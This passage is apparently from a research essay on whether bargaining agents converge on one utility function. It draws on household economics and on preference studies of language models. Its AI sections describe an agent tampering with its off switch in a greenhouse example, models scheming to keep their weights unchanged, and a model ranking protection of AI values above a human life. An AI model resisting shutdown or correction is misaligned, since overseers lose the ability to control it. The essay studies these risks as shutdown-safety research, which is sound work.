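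Wentworth and Lorell could reply that Alice and Bob should have made a contract before the court ruled. Suppose they both thought the award had an even chance, and they insured each other against the decision. The weights would then be 13 to 9 and a loaf would cost 1.2 bottles, whatever the court decided. Both would have a higher expected utility than without insurance. The post's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", fits this case. A complete market lets people insure against every possible event. If they trade once at the start, with the same beliefs and the same patience, a single set of weights applies from then on.

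This reply is correct for risks that people can foresee and write into an enforceable contract. But nobody can insure against being born poor, and few people can sell a share of their future wages. If traders have different beliefs, their weights shift with the evidence even in a complete market. So a representative agent is sometimes missing because of a gap in the market that someone could profit from filling, but more often because contracts are too costly or because wealth changed hands in ways nobody could have traded on in advance.

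### Two models of a household

Couples are a better test of the convergence argument than markets, because two people who live together can talk, make promises and punish each other for breaking them. The simplest economic model of a household, called the unitary model, treats it as one consumer with one utility function. The model makes two predictions that survey data can test.

The first is income pooling. If only the household's total income limits what it can buy, it shouldn't matter which spouse receives the money.

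The second is symmetry. Suppose the price of beer rises by a dollar and the household gets just enough extra money to be as well off as before. Its purchases of wine should change by the same amount as its purchases of beer would if the price of wine rose by a dollar and the household were compensated in the same way. For a utility maximizer, both changes equal the second derivative of the minimum cost of reaching a given level of utility, taken with respect to the two prices, and the order of differentiation does not matter.

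The main alternative, the collective model, assumes only that the couple's decisions are Pareto-optimal. The couple maximizes a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities, but the weights may depend on prices, who earns what, and anything else that affects bargaining power. Models in which spouses follow Nash's rule, with divorce as the disagreement point, are a special case.

For example, suppose a wife and husband both have logarithmic utilities. She would spend 60 per cent of a budget on the children and 40 per cent on her own clothes, while he would spend 20 per cent on the children and 80 per cent on his own clothes. If she starts to receive money that he used to receive, and this raises her share of the weight from 40 to 50 per cent, their joint spending changes as follows.

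| Wife's share of the weight | Children | Her clothes | His clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In the unitary model, the same transfer would change nothing.

The collective model also allows symmetry to fail, but only in a limited way. A price can affect purchases by changing the wife's weight, as well as through the usual channels. This adds a term to the effect of price j on purchases of good i. The term equals the effect of price j on the weight times the effect of the weight on purchases of good i. All the asymmetries between goods must come from these added terms, because a couple has only one relative weight. With few goods, almost any data would fit this pattern, so researchers need at least five goods to test it.

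### Couples compared with single people

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both models on a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They rejected symmetry and income pooling for couples, but did not reject symmetry for people who lived alone. If single people had violated symmetry too, the fault might have been in the theory of the individual consumer or in the way the researchers estimated demand.

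Browning and Chiappori could not reject any of the restrictions that the collective model places on couples. Their study therefore supports premises 1 and 2 and counts against the idea that one fixed function describes a couple. The evidence for the premises is weaker than the evidence against a fixed function, because a test can miss a violation and the collective model permits many more patterns of demand than the unitary model.

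An earlier study gives some idea of what affects the weights. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) assumed that Canadian couples without children made efficient decisions, and used the couples' purchases to estimate how much of their spending went to each partner. The division depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on the couple's lifetime wealth. Because the study assumed premise 1, its results are evidence only about premise 3.

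Not all households appear to be efficient. In 1996 Christopher Udry published a study of farming families in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives control separate plots. The families used less labour and fertilizer on the women's plots than on similar plots that men in the same household planted with the same crop in the same year. Udry estimated that they lost about 6 per cent of their output by not moving some of these resources to the women's plots. This is direct evidence against premise 1. However, a wife may have good reason not to hand her plot over to her husband if she expects to lose control of it and of the income it brings her.

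### The British child benefit reform

Comparing wives who earn more with wives who earn less does not reliably test income pooling, because the two groups may also differ in their tastes. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales avoided this problem by studying a change that couples had not chosen.

Until the late 1970s, the British state provided much of its support for families with children through a tax allowance, which usually increased the father's take-home pay. The government then replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother, which moved a substantial sum from husbands to wives. If couples pooled their incomes, this transfer should not have affected what they bought.

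Lundberg and her co-authors used the Family Expenditure Survey, an official record of what British households bought, to compare spending before and after the reform. After the reform, families with children spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. This matches the example above and counts against premise 3, because the couple's weights seem to depend on who receives the money.

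The timing alone can't rule out other causes, such as changes in fashion or in the prices of different kinds of clothing. Julie Hotchkiss reported in 2005 that spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's among couples without children, who received no benefit. But Jennifer Ward-Batts rejected income pooling in 2008 after analysing individual households instead of group averages.

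The survey also interviewed different families each year, so it cannot show whether existing couples renegotiated their agreements or newer couples made different ones. This distinction matters for premise 3 because spouses who had committed to a plan would have kept their old weights when the government changed the rules.

### Whether spouses keep their weights

In 2007 Maurizio Mazzocco published a test of whether spouses can commit themselves in this way. If they can, they agree on weights when they marry, taking into account what they expect to happen, and later divide resources according to those weights even if one of them unexpectedly becomes much better able to manage alone. If they can't, they bargain again whenever circumstances change.

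Mazzocco compared the equations for how a household's spending should change from one period to the next with and without commitment between spouses. The equations without commitment contain all the terms in the equations with commitment, plus terms for the factors that affect bargaining power. If spouses keep their weights, these extra terms should be zero. Using data from the American Consumer Expenditure Survey, he strongly rejected that hypothesis.

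This is the most direct test of premise 3 in a household. It also bears on premise 6, because spouses who could enforce any agreement would have no reason to give up the gains from a fixed plan. The test can't measure how often spouses renegotiate, because a couple that renegotiates every month and one that does so twice in thirty years would both violate commitment.

More recent work tries to tell these couples apart. In a study first circulated in 2022, Alexandros Theloudis, Jorge Velilla, Pierre-André Chiappori and their co-authors distinguished three kinds of couple:

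- With full commitment, the weights never respond to news about either spouse's prospects.
- With no commitment, the weights depend only on the spouses' current situation.
- With limited commitment, the weights change only when one spouse would otherwise leave, as in the farmers' agreement to share their harvests, so old news continues to affect the couple's decisions.

"Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply" tested how current and past news affected the hours spouses worked, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families for decades. It rejected both full commitment and no commitment, and found strong evidence for limited commitment.

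If the researchers are right, an observer who estimated a typical couple's weights this year would probably predict next year's decisions well, but could be badly wrong after one spouse received a large promotion or inheritance. This conclusion depends on the model, because the researchers infer the weights from people's working hours.

### Pairs who share a risk

Survey researchers can rarely see which agreements a couple considered and rejected. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the options and can check whether a pair has missed a better one.

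In 2004 John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling tested whether pairs share risks efficiently. Suppose a pair owns a gamble that pays £30 or £70 with equal probability. One partner cares only about the average payout, and the other is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of the payout. If they split the money evenly, each gets £15 or £35, which is worth £25 to the first partner but only about as much as a certain £24 to the cautious one. Both do better if the cautious partner always gets £24.50 and the other takes the rest, which is £5.50 or £45.50 and averages £25.50.

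Pairs in the experiment often failed to exploit such opportunities. Bone and his co-authors had thought a wish for fairness might be the reason, since an equal split looks fair and is easy to agree on, but they found little evidence for this. The difficulty seemed to be that pairs who also had to choose between gambles concentrated on that choice and neglected how to divide the one they picked.

This is evidence against premise 1 in a setting that should favour it, because the partners could talk and only a little money was at stake. But they were strangers who met once, and a couple that has insured each other for years has had much more time to find a good arrangement.

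### Groups and the expected-utility axioms

Other experiments bear on premise 4 by comparing the choices of groups and individuals in problems like the one Allais devised. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro gave such problems to established couples in a study published in 2005. The couples violated expected-utility theory in the same ways whether the partners decided together or alone. Their joint choices were typically more cautious than their individual ones.

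Bettina Rockenbach, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Barbara Mathauschek found a similar result with teams of three in 2007. The teams conformed to expected-utility theory no better than individuals did, but they chose combinations of gambles with a higher average payoff and less risk.

Groups do seem better than individuals at avoiding plain mistakes. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin studied choices in which one option offered at least as good a chance as the other of winning at least any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. Almost nobody would knowingly choose the worse option, but many people choose it when it is hard to tell which option is worse. The researchers found in 2007 that groups made this error much less often than individuals, and larger groups less often than smaller ones.

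These results fit the finding that people who notice that their choices violate transitivity usually correct them, while many who notice a violation of independence leave their choices unchanged. Discussion helps mainly when one member can point out an error that the others will recognize.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of bargaining. The convergence argument starts with members who each maximize expected utility, and many participants did not. A couple may make the choices that Allais described because both partners would have made them alone. A cleaner test of premise 4 would select people whose own choices satisfy independence, pair each with someone who wants something different, and see whether they pay for a coin toss to settle the matter fairly.

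## What it takes to treat a system as one agent with one objective

If bargaining always produced a single fixed utility function, we could treat a couple, a company or a merged AI as one agent. We could work out its objective from a sample of its choices and predict its other choices, including ones it had never faced. If bargaining only partly converges on one utility function, as it seems to in households, we can do this only for decisions that a single agreement covers. How much convergence we need depends on what we want to use the utility function for.

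### Three uses of a utility function

The least demanding use of a utility function is to redescribe what a system has already done. Suppose John orders a mushroom pizza on Monday, cheese on Tuesday and anchovy on Wednesday, from a menu of five toppings. There are 125 possible histories of three orders. If a function gives 1 to this history and 0 to the other 124, John has maximized it, and so would someone who chose the same three pizzas by rolling a die. To apply the function to Thursday, we have to extend it to histories of four orders. We can make any of the five toppings the best one to order next, and all five extensions fit the first three days equally well, so the function doesn't predict what he will order on Thursday.

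SJ Beard makes this objection in *Agency is not a natural kind*, a sceptical post about utility maximization. Beard imagines someone who has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer, and who avoids money pumps by refusing to change career for anything that isn't strictly better. If a critic calls this policy a utility function under another name, Beard answers that almost any behaviour counts as maximizing something. The money-pump argument doesn't show that rational agents must be utility maximizers, because this person can avoid money pumps without adopting a single ranking with definite distances between outcomes.

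Requiring the function to be simple helps, but not always. The numerical operations a language model uses to produce each word may minimize a fairly simple function. But that would be a function of numbers inside the network, and we might learn nothing from it about what the model will try to achieve in a conversation.

A more valuable use is prediction. We describe the outcomes in advance, fit a utility function to some of the system's choices, and check whether it predicts choices from new menus. This works only if the system maximizes the same function whatever the menu. To predict next year's choices as well, the function must stay fixed as time passes and evidence comes in, which is the most ambitious reading of convergence.

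The third use treats the function as a working part of the system, as in a chess program that scores positions and picks the move with the best score. Consistent choices can't establish that a system works this way, because two systems can make the same choices by different means. The distinction matters if we want to change what a system pursues, because editing a function does that only if the system uses the function to choose, rather than an observer using it to describe the system's choices.

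### Two couples and a market

If a couple agreed on a plan when they married and have kept to it, one weighted sum of their utilities predicts every decision the plan covers, provided they have the same beliefs and the same patience. If their beliefs or patience differ, an observer needs each partner's forecasts and discount factors as well as the original weights. Neither partner has to calculate anything, and they may follow the weights closely just by giving way on whatever matters more to the other.

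A couple that renegotiates is harder to predict. A weighted sum of the partners' utilities, fitted to this year's decisions, will predict later ones until one partner's prospects outside the marriage change enough to make them renegotiate. If they use Nash's rule with a fixed disagreement point, an observer can still predict their agreements from the product of their gains, but they will not maximize expected utility as a couple.

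| System | When one weighted sum predicts choices from new menus | Whether the system computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Couple with a fixed plan | Always within the plan, if beliefs and patience match | Only if they write the weights down and apply them |
| Couple that renegotiates | Until bargaining power changes | Usually not |
| Market | While each person's weight stays the same | No |

A competitive market can maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities even though nobody in it knows the weights or adds up the utilities. Each buyer looks only at prices and a budget. The function isn't stored anywhere in the market, so nobody can edit it directly, but a government can change the weights by taxing some people and paying others.

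### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on a system not having a complete utility function. Thornley's proposal is meant to produce agents that don't resist shutdown. In the 2024 version, designers train an agent to have preferences between histories of the same length, but none between one in which it shuts down early and one in which it runs longer. His 2025 paper calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". He proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

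Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse and values only the number of tomatoes it harvests. There is an even chance that its owner will switch it off after one week. The AI can tamper with the switch, which reduces its harvest by one tomato but raises the chance of a second week to 90 per cent.

| | Leaves the switch alone | Tampers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest if it runs for one week | 10 | 9 |
| Harvest if it runs for two weeks | 20 | 19 |
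| Expected harvest | 15 | 18 |

An ordinary maximizer tampers, because 18 is more than 15. An agent that satisfies Thornley's conditions compares the harvests for each length separately. Tampering yields one fewer tomato at either length, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It still has a reason to grow tomatoes well, because more tomatoes are better at either length.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatens this arrangement. The agent prefers a two-week run with 20 tomatoes to a two-week run with 15, but doesn't rank a one-week run with 10 against either, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. By their argument, it could gain from a randomized contract that sometimes exchanges the 15-tomato run for the one-week run, and sometimes the one-week run for the 20-tomato run.

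The contract leaves the chance of an early shutdown unchanged, but if both exchanges become part of the agent's preferences, the agent now ranks the short run between the two long ones. The next time it can choose between 20 tomatoes over two weeks and a shutdown after one week, it will choose to keep running, and it may give up a tomato to prevent the shutdown.

An agent can avoid sure losses without signing such a contract, as the dispute over completing preferences showed, but nothing requires it to keep the gaps in its preferences. The proposal therefore relies on training to preserve them. Thornley and his co-authors have trained small agents in simulated grid worlds, with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goal whichever length they chose. They couldn't rewrite their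 own preferences, however, so the experiment couldn't test whether a more capable agent would fill the gaps later.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends a broader version of the same idea. It argues that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a limited task but fit no overall utility function. Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems to apply less strongly to a tool that makes one narrow kind of decision, because it has fewer opportunities to trade across gaps in its preferences than an agent that plans for years.

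### Pressure to adopt an explicit utility function

Dai draws a different warning from the theory of mergers, that agents might become explicit maximizers before they understand what their utility functions ought to be. If agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, they can form large and powerful coalitions. Other agents, including people and the AIs that serve them, would then have a reason to become explicit maximizers too, either to join a coalition or to defend themselves against one.

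The final utility function would represent the members' wishes badly, even though the result would look like convergence. A member who cares about friendship, beauty and fairness, but can't say how much of one is worth how much of another, would have to invent exchange rates before negotiating. The bargain would be efficient only according to those invented rates.

Companies are a partial precedent. Their official aim, increasing shareholder value, is simple enough for outsiders to understand, which helps companies raise money and take each other over. Royal marriages could unite kingdoms, as in Spain, partly because people treated a country's interests as those of its ruling family. Similarly, if a small council came to control the most powerful AI, a dictatorship could join in return for a seat for its dictator. A democracy might be too divided over giving its leader so much power.

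These examples suggest that agents merge more easily when others can read their goals, and an agent can have readable goals without maximizing expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer whose goals are buried in a neural network would be hard to merge with. Agents might therefore face pressure towards simple goals, whether or not they obey the independence axiom.

Agents that foresee this pressure have some reason to resist it together, since few would want simpler goals for their own sake. People might also avoid spelling out their values by giving an AI a simple instruction, such as to keep them alive and later hand over the resources it has gathered. The instruction would refer to whatever people turn out to want, so they wouldn't need to simplify their values, but they would have to trust the AI to hand the resources over.

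### An economy as another stable form

Anna Salamon questions whether capable minds must become expected-utility maximizers. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, she notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as a maximizer with a fixed goal might. They may do this because any sufficiently capable mind would, or because they are imitating what people have written about such minds, just as people who learn decision theory sometimes start calculating their expected utility. She guesses that several simple mathematical models of a mind could each be stable and reinforce themselves for a time.

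Her tentative second example is an economy. It gets better at achieving things over time, but it has no fixed utility function because its members gain and lose influence. It also violates independence, for a reason she credits to Garrabrant. Suppose a town builds whichever project attracts more money. Alice has $100 for a park and Bob has $90 for a library, so the town builds the park. If there were a chance of a flood, Alice, who lives by the river, would spend $20 on sandbags. If the flood then never came, she would have only $80 left for the park, and the town would build the library. So adding a chance of a flood changes what the town builds when there is no flood.

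Salamon calls an economy only a "maybe-example", because she knows of no mathematical account of how it stays stable despite invaders, thieves and people who manipulate its institutions for their own gain. She also calls expected-utility maximizers a maybe-example, because nobody has explained how such a mind would stop new goals from taking over parts of it.

A commenter on Salamon's post argued that agents that care only about the distant future will, other things equal, have more effect on it than agents that also care about other things. Salamon replied that they might do this by creating agents unlike themselves. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who enjoyed mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. The world would then contain many minds with other goals, even if a single-minded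 one had created them.

Beard is more sceptical still, regarding agency as a useful way to describe complicated systems rather than a distinct kind of thing with an ideal form. On this view, it is a mistake to treat people as failed utility maximizers and to expect better-designed minds to succeed. Beard also worries that calling AI systems goal-directed may help make them goal-directed, because such descriptions enter their training data and influence how developers train them.

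One reply is that companies will pay for AI that pursues goals well, for example by running a business, whatever researchers think about the nature of agency. This demand is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it is weaker evidence that such AI will have a single utility function, because a system can be very good at running a business without ranking every pair of outcomes.

### Fitting one function to a language model

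Researchers can easily test whether a utility function predicts a language model's choices, because they can ask the model thousands of questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, required 23 models to say which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

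They then fitted a function that gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a random variation with standard deviation σₓ. It predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The function predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle also fell with capability, to below 1 per cent in the largest models.

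Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries, which bear on premise 4. The more capable a model was, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Their results on delayed payments fit the description of a single agent less well. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve. Jackson and Yariv derived the same kind of curve by averaging the preferences of people with different degrees of patience. An agent that reapplies such a curve from each new date will sometimes abandon its own plans, so a utility function that fits its choices today may not fit its choices next year.

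A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of office work. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. However, a concurrent study of revealed preferences by Yamin and co-authors, which Wang and colleagues cite, found only moderate coherence.

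Models are especially consistent when the options are simple. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes assets to models by their expected return and standard deviation alone, and finds that the models' choices satisfy transitivity and continuity perfectly or almost perfectly. Comparing assets on two numbers is much easier than comparing a cured disease with a change in the law, so this result doesn't show whether a model has a consistent ranking of everything.

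### When the same question comes up in a different task

A model's utility function may change with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in five settings: answering a bare question, or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But on average across the models, about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates between outcomes were even less stable, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script,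 and in none in the other settings.

Random variation is unlikely to explain this. In a related test on country preferences, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons between settings for one Llama model, but in only 10 per cent after rewording the questions and 5 per cent after changing how randomly the model picks its words. They leave open whether the models' preferences changed or the models were predicting what a school essay or a Reddit post should say. Either way, a function fitted in one setting gives wrong exchange rates in another. Greater capability didn't help either, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive.

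### Several rankings inside one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a model contains several consistent rankings. They tested seven models whose parameters anyone can download on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

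The main test checks whether a single ranking with random noise could produce such patterns. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition too often for chance to explain.

The test assumes that every outcome has the same amount of noise, but the function Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the noise to differ. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 10, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the first over the second 54 per cent of the time, the second over the third 92 per cent, and the first over the third only 58 per cent. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ranking. Cycles like the one with the athlete are stronger evidence against a single ranking.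 Under this formula, a model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time, so a single ranking can't produce a cycle of majority choices.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs they had held back. The mixture often predicted better than a single ranking, mostly in the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for three of the tasks but about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas. The highest estimates are the least reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five.

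A system can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings, even though there is one right answer. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the main one put it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement between subagents.

The mixture also differs from a bargain, because each answer follows one ranking drawn at random, much as a couple might settle each decision by drawing lots. Bargainers who could reach an efficient agreement would not normally do this, since they could gain by giving way on the questions that mattered less to them. So even if the rankings are real, the model's choices are no evidence of a bargain between them.

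### Choosing an outcome and working for it

An agent that ranks one outcome above another should be willing to do something to bring about the one it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models are willing to do so. They first fitted rankings for seven models in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

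They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome was tied to each entry. For comparison, the researchers also varied other parts of the instructions.

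| First entry compared with second | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the drop in quality for harmful outcomes shows they didn't ignore the stakes altogether. So a ranking can predict a model's answers to direct questions very well without predicting how hard it will work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

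A ranking might still be part of how the model works internally. Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates an outcome's utility from the activity inside a network. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the function fitted directly to those choices. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses that information to choose. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the activity the probe measures and check whether the model's choices and efforts change to match.
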